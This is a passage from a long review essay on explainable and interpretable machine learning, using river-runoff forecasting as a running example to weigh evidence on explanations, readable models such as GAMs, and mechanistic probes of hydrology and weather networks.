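Even the effect on trust is modest in the wider literature. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.19 between explainability and trust, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Explainability therefore accounts for less than 4% of the variation in trust (the square of 0.19). Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires.

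A high trust rating also doesn't show that an explanation was any good. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Eiband and colleagues (2019) in which "placebic" explanations, which contained no real information about the recommendation, produced about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones. District staff who say that SHAP charts make them more confident might have said the same about charts of random numbers. A researcher could test this by showing some of them such a chart.

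### Predicting the model and noticing its errors

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is one of the best-known early tests of whether people use a model better when they can see how it works. In its four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices with a model's help. In the main comparison, all participants saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some could also see the model, a linear formula that used either two or eight features of the apartment. The study tested a readable model, not a post-hoc explanation, but its results give reason for caution about both.

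Participants who saw the two-feature formula were clearly better at guessing what the model would predict. In the first experiment, they also reported more confidence in their model than people who had an eight-feature black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But their own price estimates followed the model no more closely. Following it more closely would have improved their estimates on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than the people using it.

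The researchers then showed participants an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. Participants who could see the formula, and therefore the cause of the error, corrected the prediction less than those who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment with lower prices.

The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the odd layout. In another experiment, they showed some participants a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the difference between the two groups almost disappeared. Predicting a model's output and noticing its mistakes are therefore separate skills, and a presentation that improves one can weaken the other.

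Later researchers paid more attention to professionals. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), by Kaur and colleagues, studied how data scientists use interpretability tools. Kaur also worked on *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), which cites that study among several that call for evaluating explanations on concrete tasks and checking how well users understand the principles behind them. In its own interviews with ten machine-learning practitioners, most used a new explanation tool successfully, but they struggled with background concepts such as the probability of a class before any evidence comes in. The paper recommends tutorials even for experienced users. An engineer who doesn't know what a baseline is will probably have similar trouble with a SHAP chart.

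### Do explanations improve decisions?

The most encouraging result for engineering comes from a Siemens electronics factory. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked workers to sort product images into faultless and defective. Each worker judged 200 images, and the total of 9,600 judgements implies 48 workers. All saw a model's quality score from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marked where the model had apparently found a defect.

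The second experiment used the same design with 113 American radiologists, who each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The main measure in both experiments was balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on items with and without a defect or lesion.

| Result | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
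| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory workers improved on every measure and took no longer over each image. The radiologists' overall accuracy also rose, but only because they rejected fewer of the model's correct predictions, and they accepted more of its wrong ones. Hatherley and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that explanations help doctors both to follow a model when it is right and to overrule it when it is wrong, but only the factory workers got better at overruling wrong predictions.

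The model alone had an accuracy of 95.6% in the factory and 82.2% on the X-rays. In both settings, people who saw only its score did worse than the model, and people with heatmaps did slightly better. Much of the heatmaps' benefit therefore came from discouraging people from overruling a good model. An organisation could get most of that benefit by accepting the model's output, although it would lose the workers' skill at catching the remaining errors.

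Most experiments have found much smaller effects. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies of people choosing between options with or without a model's help. The meta-analysis measured differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be compared. People who had both a prediction and an explanation scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people with no help. They scored only 0.09 higher than people who had the prediction alone, in an analysis covering 7,706 participants. If scores follow a bell curve, an average performer in the explanation group would do better than about 54% of the people who saw only the prediction.

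The benefit for feature attributions alone was 0.11, and Haag found no significant difference between them and other types of explanation. Study quality made more difference. The benefit of an explanation was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero, in those with a low risk. Factory results like Senoner and colleagues' are therefore unusual, and an agency should not expect them by default.

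### Why explanations help with some tasks

Some of these differences may come from what a person can do with the information. When a heatmap marks a patch of a circuit board in red, a factory worker can compare that spot with a picture of a faultless board and see within seconds, without relying on the model, whether a component is missing.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) develops a similar idea mathematically. It measures an explanation's potential value by how much a perfectly rational user could improve a decision with the information it brings out. The explanation adds value only if that information is relevant and the person isn't already using it. The paper uses this measure to reanalyse two earlier experiments. When people tried to detect deceptive texts, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. When people judged whether a text was positive or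 negative, the explanations helped little because they added almost nothing to what the readers already knew. The paper suggests first running a pilot without explanations to learn what information people are missing.

*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a systematic review of experiments with heatmaps, found that the results depended strongly on how accurate the model was. The features of the explanations had "surprisingly little impact".

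These findings suggest that a SHAP chart would help a river forecaster most when it points to something the forecaster can check now. Suppose the chart shows that one station's low reading has cut the forecast by a fifth. The forecaster can compare that station with its neighbours and may discover a frozen sensor. The chart helps much less with judging whether the river will run low, because nobody can check that until summer.

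There is little direct evidence on forecasting. Haag's meta-analysis covered only choices between categories, not numerical estimates such as a river's flow. The apartment experiments involved numerical estimates, but the participants were not professionals. *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (2025), a project with South Korea's National Institute of Meteorological Sciences, studied users in a forecasting field. It identified three things that an explanation of a black-box weather model should provide: the model's record in different kinds of rainfall, its confidence in each output, and its reasoning, which is the only one of the three that a feature attribution addresses.

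In some cases, showing a model's confidence may be more useful than explaining its predictions. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reviews an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) with more than 1,500 participants. Explanations did not significantly improve people's performance compared with showing them the model's confidence. An irrigation district could run the same comparison by giving some staff a SHAP chart and others a range of likely flows.

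### Finding faults in a model

Debugging is a promising use of attributions because the user can test them. Suppose a runoff model performs suspiciously well, and a SHAP chart attributes most of its prediction to a reservoir reading. The engineer looks up the reading and finds that staff entered it after the season ended, so it already reflected the flow that the model was supposed to predict. The engineer can remove that input, retrain the model and check whether its performance collapses. A misleading chart would waste some of the engineer's time but would not deprive growers of water.

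Ribeiro and colleagues illustrated this use when they introduced LIME. Their classifier appeared to distinguish wolves from huskies, but LIME showed that it relied on the snow in the background. Anyone who saw that explanation would expect the classifier to fail on a husky in the snow, and could test this on a few photographs.

Attributions are less dependable for finding faults that nobody suspects. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge a study by Adebayo and colleagues (2022), *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*. A spurious correlation is a pattern that holds in the training data but not in general, like the one between wolves and snow. Snow is easy to recognise as irrelevant to identifying a wolf, but an engineer may find it much harder to notice that a runoff model relies on a snow station in the wrong valley, because it looks reasonable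 for a snow station to receive a large share of the attribution.

A chart that looks sensible is therefore weak evidence that a model is sound. The word "interpretable" is most justified here when a developer is investigating a possible fault and a separate test follows.

### When explanations increase misplaced reliance

An explanation can make bad advice more persuasive. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people were more likely to accept the model's advice when it came with an explanation, even if the advice was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues cite work by Vered and colleagues (2023) in which explanations sometimes increased automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine instead of looking for evidence, but also a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) in which explanations reduced overreliance in some conditions.

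*Imperfections of XAI* (2025), a study with 136 participants, found that incorrect explanations affected both how much people relied on a model and how well they performed with it. This is one reason defenders of purpose-built explanations cannot ignore whether an attribution matches what the model computes.

Average accuracy can hide these effects, as it did for the radiologists. A better design records each person's decision before and after they see the model's advice. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) does this with people who monitor drones for cyberattacks. It measures how often people benefit by switching to the model's advice and how often they benefit by keeping their own judgement. If the second rate falls, people may be abandoning correct decisions because of incorrect advice. An agency could collect the same data by asking forecasters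 to write down an estimate before they open the model's output.

Writing down an estimate first may also protect against overreliance. Hatherley and colleagues recommend "cognitive forcing", such as making users commit to a judgement or wait 30 seconds before the advice appears. The apartment experiments offer some support. When participants had to estimate every price before seeing the model, those shown its formula corrected its mistakes better than similar participants had in the earlier experiments.

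The irrigation district could also use a warning like the note about unusual apartments. In the warm, wet winter for which runoff models A and C gave different forecasts, a SHAP chart for either model would divide its forecast among the inputs without any sign of trouble. A line above the chart could warn the engineer that no past year had combined so little snow with so much precipitation.

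## The view that only a readable model is transparent

Instead of explaining the neural network, the irrigation engineer could replace it with a model simple enough to read. Rudin argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should do this, because a separate explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong, and its user can't tell when. If the explanation always matched the black box, it could replace the black box. A readable model of similar accuracy often exists, so Rudin sees little reason to take the risk.

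The claim about accuracy matters most in practice. If the network forecast the river much better than any readable model could, growers might reasonably prefer it even with a flawed explanation.

### Must a separate explanation be wrong?

Rudin's argument works for the explanations she mainly has in mind, which are themselves models, such as LIME's linear formula. If the formula reproduced the network's forecast in every possible year, the district could use the formula and discard the network. If it matched the network only 90% of the time, it would give the wrong account of the network's forecasts the other 10%.

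A substitute model can match a black box's outputs but produce them in a different way. Some US courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a substitute could imitate the scores by using race even if COMPAS never did.

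A SHAP chart is a different kind of explanation, because it doesn't forecast anything. The attribution (10, 10) for runoff model D is exactly right for its baseline, although it omits that D multiplies its inputs. An incomplete summary can still be accurate, so Rudin's claim that "Explanations must be wrong" is too strong when applied to summaries. Rudin comes close to accepting this in proposing to call such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

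A true summary can still leave out too much to be useful. In Rudin's example, a heatmap shows which parts of a dog photograph a network used as evidence for "Siberian husky", and the heatmap for "transverse flute" looks essentially the same. Both may correctly show the parts the network used, but neither shows why it would assign one label rather than the other.

The claim that users can't tell when an explanation is wrong also needs qualifying. An engineer with access to the network can run it and the substitute formula on this year's readings and see whether the forecasts agree. That check catches wrong outputs but not wrong reasons, as the COMPAS dispute shows. Rudin concludes that people who can't be sure of an explanation can't trust it or the black box. This seems too strict when mistakes do little harm. An engineer who inspects a snow sensor because of a misleading chart loses a morning,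 but a grower who plants less because of one may lose a year's income.

### How readable models work

Rudin usually calls a model interpretable if its designer has restricted its form, either to make it useful to someone or to make it obey known facts, though she gives no single definition. For example, a designer might require that the runoff forecast never fall when snow increases.

A *sparse linear model* multiplies a few inputs by coefficients and adds the results, like the three-term runoff formula. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) notes that the readability of linear models often comes down to having few nonzero coefficients. A training procedure can favour small models by minimising

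error + λ × size

where λ is the price of one more term. If the error is the share of cases that the model misclassifies and λ is 0.01, an extra term has to remove at least one percentage point of error to earn its place. Finding the best small model can be a very hard computation. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that methods designed to produce sparse models took significantly longer to train.

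A *short decision tree* or *rule list* uses a few yes-or-no tests. Rudin gives a list that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list's error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. This comparison is weak evidence against complex machine learning because COMPAS doesn't use it. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would apparently be readable if its owner published it.

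A *generalised additive model*, or GAM, gives each input its own curve:

forecast = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β₀ is a constant and each f is a function of one input, with a shape learned from the data. If every f is a straight line, the GAM is an ordinary linear model. Curves allow more realistic patterns. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives the example of predicting reoffending, where the risk should fall with age and then level off.

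Suppose the irrigation district fits a GAM to its records, with 100 as the forecast for an average year. Its snow curve might pass through these points:

| Snowpack, % of average | Change in forecast runoff |
|---|---|
| 40 | −34 |
| 70 | −16 |
| 100 | 0 |
| 130 | +15 |
| 160 | +16 |

The engineer can see that when snowpack is below average, each further ten-point drop reduces runoff by five or six units. Above 130 the curve is almost flat, which is odd because more snow should still mean more water. The engineer checks the records and finds only two winters with that much snow, one of them followed by a very dry spring. The flat section is probably an artifact of the limited data, and the engineer can correct it or warn people about it.

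This year the snowpack is at 70% of average, which contributes −16. The curve for autumn soil moisture contributes −14 and the temperature curve −1, so the forecast is 100 − 16 − 14 − 1 = 69. A bar chart of these numbers would look much like the network's SHAP chart, but it would show the whole calculation. The grower who asked how the program got its answer could check it by hand. The other grower still couldn't tell from it whether the dry soil will absorb the meltwater, because the soil curve only shows how runoff has varied with soil moisture in the past.

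A readable model also makes it easier to use information that isn't in the data. If a wildfire burned the upper valley last summer, the engineer can see that none of the model's curves accounts for fire and can adjust the forecast by hand. Rudin makes the same point about COMPAS, which does not factor in the seriousness of the current crime, though many judges may not know this.

The main weakness of GAMs is in handling interactions between inputs. Suppose snow and precipitation varied independently around their averages. In runoff model D, which multiplies them, extra snow would raise the forecast in wet years and lower it in dry ones. These effects would cancel out, so a GAM would fit a flat line for each input. Designers can add terms that depend on two inputs, which people can view as coloured maps. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes this extension as much more expressive while preserving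 "a degree of interpretability". GAMs lose accuracy when many inputs interact at once, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026).

### Why many good models might include a readable one

Runoff models A, B and C fit the same record equally well. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called this situation the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The *Rashomon set* contains every model f, within some chosen class, for which

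L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

where L measures error, f* is the best model and ε is the largest difference that the analyst is willing to ignore. Definitions vary, as *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) explains, partly because some researchers measure error on the training data and others on new data.

Rudin uses the set to explain why accurate readable models should be common. If many different models forecast about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. The later paper attributes this to noise, the part of the outcome that the inputs cannot determine. For example, spring rain affects a river's summer flow, but nobody knows in winter how much will fall. A very flexible model fits the random variation in past years and then forecasts new ones badly, so the analyst has to choose from simpler models, many of which perform alike. Simple functions can also approximate complicated ones. A wiggly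 curve usually has smoother curves close to it, and if they forecast about as well, they are in the set too.

Rudin saw this while working to predict manhole fires and explosions on New York City's power grid. The data included dispatchers' typed notes and electrical records from the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. But power engineers could read the simple model, and their comments helped the team correct the data and refine the problem, which improved accuracy.

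The argument makes a readable model likely but doesn't guarantee one. A thousand neural networks trained from different random starting points could form a large Rashomon set with no readable model in it. The argument also holds only if simple models can approximate the complex ones, and someone still has to find those simple models. Rudin expects a weaker effect in problems with little noise, such as recognising a chair in a photograph. Seasonal river forecasting is a noisy problem. Its records are also short, which may be one reason to expect simple components to do well in systems such as M4, the Natural Resources Conservation Service's forecasting model.

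### Why those models also make explanations arbitrary

The same abundance of models is a problem for anyone who explains only one of them. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes two equally accurate lending models, one of which would refuse a loan that the other would approve. It cites Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), who call the result a "crisis of justifiability". An applicant can fairly ask why the bank used the model that refused. The choice between runoff models A and C is just as arbitrary, but it determines whether snow gets all or none of the credit for a snowy, wet year.

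This is a problem for readable models too, since A, B and C are all short formulas. Reading A shows exactly what it computes but gives no reason to prefer it to C. According to Rudin, Breiman originally used the effect to argue against simple statistical models. Two statisticians could each find a model that passed the usual tests and draw different conclusions about nature.

Readable models make the problem easier to see. An engineer who has both formulas can see that they will disagree in a warm, wet winter. With two neural networks, someone would have to think of that winter and test it. For some readable types, including decision trees and GAMs, researchers can list every good model. *VAR* (2025) notes that this lets people study how the models differ in structure, predictions and how much they rely on each input. A SHAP chart of a network is arbitrary in another way, because the analyst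 chooses a baseline as well as a model.

Rudin sees a benefit in having so many good models, because experts can choose one that makes sense to them. That is a reasonable way to choose, but the model can't then be used as evidence for the belief that guided the choice. For example, if a hydrologist picks model A because they think snow ought to dominate, the district can't later cite it as evidence that snow does.

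### How much accuracy readability costs in tables of measurements

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), early defenders of post-hoc explanation, accepted in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* that readable models were sometimes as accurate as black boxes, but called restricting machine learning to them "often a severe limitation".

Many comparisons on tabular data, where each row is a case and each column an input, have supported Rudin. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither type of model was consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets with more cases or more inputs, but their advantage shrank over time. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), a GAM called the Explainable Boosting Machine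 (EBM) performed about as well as LightGBM, a leading method that adds together many decision trees. Across 24 real-world datasets, EBM's average score for ranking cases correctly was 0.908 and LightGBM's was 0.909, where 1 is perfect.

A tougher comparison gives less favourable results. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public leaderboard based on 51 datasets, selected by hand from 1,053. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess, where a lead of 400 points means that a model should win about ten times for every loss. Elo ratings don't measure the margin of each win, so the leaderboard also reports how much each model would have to reduce its error, on average, to match the best model on each dataset. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) published these results. Regression here means predicting a number, such as a river's flow.

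| Model | Elo, all 51 datasets | Error reduction needed | Elo, 13 regression datasets | Error reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained black box) | 1,957 | 4% | 2,395 | 1% |
| LightGBM (many trees) | 1,411 | 17% | 1,515 | 11% |
| EBM (GAM) | 1,254 | 21% | 1,150 | 16% |
| Linear model | 988 | 34% | 435 | 39% |

Every model except Kumo-Tabular is in its strongest form, which combines several tuned versions. Kumo-Tabular belongs to a newer group of models that learn from a large collection of other tables and then make predictions for a new table without further training.

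The ratings imply that LightGBM would beat the EBM on about 70% of all datasets and nearly 90% of the regression ones, although 13 datasets are too few for a precise estimate. Their errors differ only modestly. The gap between the EBM and the best pretrained model is much larger, and most older comparisons didn't include pretrained models. Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems because they can't. The newer results make that hard to accept as a general rule, though averages could hide some very noisy datasets on which every method does equally well.

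Some of the lost accuracy may come from restricting GAMs more than necessary. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes models in which the curve for one input can change when another input crosses a threshold. In regression, these models closed a median of 37% of the gap between GAMs and XGBoost, another method that combines many trees.

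These averages cannot settle the question for a particular river. The district would have to fit both kinds of model to its own records and compare their errors in years not used for fitting. Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. A stronger proposal would ban a black box wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the deployer must prove that no such readable model exists, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely be allowed. Such proof may be impossible in practice, so the reporting rule looks more workable.

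### Images and long time series

Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in image recognition, where single pixels mean little and a short formula based on them would be useless. One alternative to a black box is a network with a layer of prototypes, which are parts of training images. To identify a bird, the network compares patches of the photograph with prototypes such as the typical head and throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, then adds up the similarities. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on. A person can read the final sum, but a deep network still calculates the similarities.

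*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to text. Its model, Steerling-8B, passes its results through a layer of named concepts before producing words. It scored within about 10% of the average for similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. Here too, the readable layer sits on top of a large network that nobody can follow.

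Long time series are also difficult because they give a linear model so many coefficients. The groundwater network described earlier takes sixty time steps of pumping, recharge, temperature and precipitation as input, and a linear model of the same data would need 240 coefficients. An engineer would normally replace the raw series with summaries such as total rain over the past month. The forecast then depends on how well the engineer chose the summaries.

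There is less evidence on how much accuracy forecasters lose by using only readable models. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets that includes tests in which models predict later cases from earlier ones. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that tuned neural networks did best on these time-ordered datasets, but many of the datasets are also very large, which may explain part of the advantage. The only readable models in Cheng and colleagues' rankings for this benchmark are linear. Across its 44 regression datasets, time-ordered or not, the best linear model would have had to cut its error by 24% to match the leaders, compared with 8% for LightGBM. A GAM might have done better, and tables sorted by date are much simpler than long sensor records.

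### When a readable type of model is too large to read

Suppose the engineer summarises the raw series and ends up with a linear model with 300 inputs. One input is the logarithm of the ratio of thirty-day to ninety-day precipitation at a station two valleys away. Critics object that this model is no easier to follow than a neural network. Lipton made much the same point about linear formulas with thousands of terms. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, asked whether all models of a supposedly interpretable type are equally interpretable.

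The objection is right about the model as a whole, since nobody can hold 300 terms in mind, but it is less convincing about single terms. In a linear model or a GAM, the engineer can look up exactly how much one input added to this year's forecast without examining the others, which is impossible in a network. However, many of the 300 inputs will describe nearly the same thing, such as rain over 30, 45 and 60 days. Their coefficients may be large and opposite in sign, so that each one means almost nothing alone.

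Rudin would not call such a model readable either. The paper cites research suggesting that people can handle about seven items at once, and Rudin later describes simple models as small enough to fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. This size limit answers the objection but weakens the evidence on accuracy, because the GAMs that compete with black boxes may be much bigger. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, the EBM that matched LightGBM had an average complexity score of 3,273. The paper's own compact models scored 0.6 to 1.4 points lower than the leaders on a 100-point scale.

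A claim that readability does not reduce accuracy should be based on a model that somebody has read. The district could limit the model's inputs before training, for instance to eight that growers would recognise, and then publish its error beside the network's.

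## The view that transparency requires knowing the mechanism

A grower can check every sum in a readable runoff model and still not learn whether dry soil soaks up the meltwater, passes it to the groundwater or loses it to the air. Some people would therefore call neither that model nor a SHAP chart transparent. They want to know the steps that lead to the result, either in the computer or in the river basin.

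### What makes something a mechanism

In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), the philosophers Machamer, Darden and Craver define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to an end condition. The entities are the parts, and the activities are what the parts do. In a river basin, the snowpack melts, the soil absorbs water and the channel carries it away. Organisation is how the parts and activities are arranged and timed. For example, meltwater reaches the soil before it reaches the channel, and soil that is already full passes the water on.

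A feature attribution is a list of factors with a size for each. It can name snow, autumn rain and temperature, but it doesn't show what they do or in what order, so a runoff model that adds its inputs and one that multiplies them can have the same chart. This omission matters most when conditions change. Someone who knows that frozen ground absorbs little water can work out what a hard frost just before the melt would do, but the list alone isn't enough to work this out unless it includes frost.

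Every mechanism contains smaller mechanisms, so anyone who says transparency requires knowing "the mechanism" has to specify how much detail is enough. Machamer and colleagues accept that researchers in each field stop at the parts and activities they treat as basic. A hydrologist can explain a flood without describing water molecules, and similarly an engineer might understand a network without accounting for every parameter.

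In *When Mechanistic Models Explain* (2006), Craver distinguishes accounts of how something might work from accounts of how it does work. If a river runs low after a snowy winter, dry soil may have absorbed the meltwater, or sun and wind may have turned much of the snow to vapour before it could melt. Either would produce the same low flow, so flow readings alone can't show which happened, though soil-moisture readings might. To show how something does work, a researcher needs evidence about its parts as well as the outcome.

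### How researchers look for a mechanism inside a network

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes a three-step cycle in which researchers break the network into components, propose what each one does, and test the proposal against the network's behaviour. If the test fails, they revise the components or the proposal and try again.

Suppose the value of one memory unit in the irrigation district's network rises every winter and falls every spring. The engineer might guess that it tracks the amount of snow. Watching it for longer won't confirm this, because many things follow the seasons. Even if the unit does track snow, the rest of the network may not use it. The engineer has to change the unit's value and see what happens to the forecast.

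One way is *ablation*, which means setting the unit to zero, or to its average value, and running the network again. Another is *activation patching*. The engineer runs the network on a snowy winter and then on the same winter with most of the snow removed from the inputs. In a further run on the low-snow inputs, the engineer overwrites the unit with its value from the snowy run. A common measure of the result is

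share restored = (patched forecast − low-snow forecast) / (snowy forecast − low-snow forecast)

If the snowy forecast is 120, the low-snow forecast is 80 and the patched forecast is 110, patching the unit restores 30 points of the 40-point difference, or 75%. That would be good evidence that information about snow reaches the forecast through this unit.

A single test can mislead, though, because two units might both store information about snow. Removing either one would then change the forecast little, while removing both would ruin it. An engineer who removed only one could wrongly conclude that the network ignores snow. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe this problem in language models. They report that Michel and colleagues (2019) switched off each of the 144 attention heads, components that move information between words,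 in a model called BERT and found that most contributed very little on their own.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for several kinds of evidence about a proposed circuit. Patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement should preserve it, and the effects should hold for new examples. Few studies of forecasting models come close to meeting this standard.

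### Snow and soil moisture inside river-flow networks

Hydrologists began by comparing memory units with stores of water. In *NeuralHydrology*, Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019) trained small LSTMs, each with ten memory units, to simulate the daily flow of two rivers from the previous year's weather. In the snowy basin, one unit's value rose and fell with the amount of water in the snowpack. The researchers applied integrated gradients to that unit instead of the final output. Precipitation raised the unit's value, sunshine lowered it, and both mattered only when the temperature was near or below freezing.

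That is how a store of snow should behave, and it shows that an attribution method can help someone form a hypothesis about a network's internals. But Kratzert and colleagues did not change the unit to see whether the simulated flow responded. They also took their snow record from another hydrological model, because the dataset had no snow measurements.

In *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022) trained one LSTM on 669 British catchments, the areas of land that drain to a given point on a river. Because a network can spread one quantity over many units, they then fitted a *probe*, a linear formula that estimates soil moisture from the values of all the memory units. The network had never received soil-moisture data, yet the probe's estimates had a median correlation of 0.85 to 0.90 with reference data for the upper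 three soil layers and 0.77 for the deepest. The probe did much worse when the researchers matched the memory with the wrong catchments or dates.

For snow, the median correlation was 0.84 across 33 snowy catchments. The probe therefore accounts for about 71% of the variation in snow (the square of the correlation), not 84% as Lees and colleagues conclude. They acknowledge that a probe can find only what someone already has data for, and that much of the memory remains unexplained. The unexplained part may be more interesting, because conventional river models already include snow and soil moisture, so they probably don't explain why LSTMs often forecast better.

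Sawant and Krejčí point out that a probe shows that information is present in a neural network, but not how the network uses it. The same limitation applies to *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026), which maps the size of a neural network's internal routing state on four dates and finds the rough shape of the river network each time. The resemblance is suggestive, but nobody altered the state to see what depended on it.

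These findings may also be unstable. Nagumo, Woods and Rico-Ramirez (2026), in *The Unreliable Narrator*, trained the same kind of network under different versions of the supporting software. In one catchment, the accuracy of the simulated flow hardly changed (0.88 ± 0.01, where 1 is perfect), but the memory units behaved noticeably differently. They want researchers to establish that a network's internals are stable before giving them any physical meaning. Lees and colleagues, however, found similar results when they retrained their network from different random starting points. Both findings could be right, because each network may contain information about snow but arrange it differently. In that case, it is safer to claim that a network tracks snow than that a particular unit represents the snowpack.

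A network that tracks snow and soil moisture can still respond wrongly to the weather. In *Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models*, Bayati, Ameli and Razavi (2026) studied an LSTM in 672 North American catchments where it performed well. They measured how its simulated flow responds to an isolated pulse of rain, warmth or evaporative demand. In more than 70% of the catchments fed mainly by rain, a brief warm spell was associated with higher simulated flow even when no rain fell. Warmth adds no water to a rain-fed river and, if anything, should reduce its flow through evaporation. Bayati and colleagues suggest that the network may not have separated the effect of temperature from that of the season.

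Another approach replaces the network's last steps with a formula people can read. *Context-Aware Concept Distillation for Trustworthy Flood Prediction* translates an LSTM's internal state into probabilities for six named causes of high flow, such as snowmelt, and forecasts the flow as a weighted sum of them, with weights that vary by type of basin. An official can read that sum, but it is part of a new model, and the original network may have used the same internal state differently.

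### Hurricanes and heatwaves inside weather models

Researchers have gone further with weather models, partly by borrowing the *sparse autoencoder* from the study of language models. A single unit in a large network often responds to several unrelated things, so its value is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the values in one layer as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers can then see when and where each pattern becomes active. They call these patterns "features", but the patterns are internal to the network, unlike the inputs in a feature attribution.

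In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) applied the tool to GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model with 36.7 million parameters. They chose the eighth of its 16 processing layers, which holds 512 numbers for each of about 41,000 points around the globe. Their autoencoder rebuilt each set of 512 numbers from at most 32 of 4,096 patterns. One pattern became active where there were tropical cyclones. As a cyclone detector, it scored 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single unit, on a scale where 1 is perfect and both missed storms and false alarms lower the score.

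They then changed the pattern's strength while GraphCast was forecasting Hurricane Ida (2021). Strengthening the pattern produced a stronger storm and weakening it produced a weaker one. A 50% increase produced an impossible runaway storm, but with smaller changes the storm kept roughly to its path and its winds still matched its air pressure. This is direct evidence, which the river-flow studies lack, that the pattern affects the forecast.

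Much of GraphCast remains unexplained. MacMillan and Ouellette found two patterns that followed the spread of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, even though the model receives no data on ice, but they describe this only as a correlation. They found no pattern for atmospheric blocking, in which a stalled weather system can bring long spells of heat or cold. They also ran the autoencoder on an untrained copy of GraphCast with random parameters and still found daily and seasonal patterns, because the weather data have those rhythms. A pattern that rises every winter is therefore weak evidence of what GraphCast has learned. They have not yet traced how the inputs activate the cyclone pattern or how the later layers turn it into wind and pressure.

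Cheon (2026), in *Beyond Linear Superposition*, attempted part of that tracing in a smaller weather model called SONNY. The autoencoder accounted for 84% of the variation in SONNY's final layer and revealed a pattern that was strongest over western Europe during the heatwave of June 2019. When Cheon added more of this pattern, the next day's forecast for Europe warmed by up to 1.4°C on average, and by more than 3°C in parts of France and the Iberian Peninsula. Cheon also describes a "circuit" in which one first-layer pattern activates the heatwave pattern and another suppresses it. The evidence for this circuit is two correlations, 0.90 and −0.90, and Cheon did not test it by intervening on the first-layer patterns.

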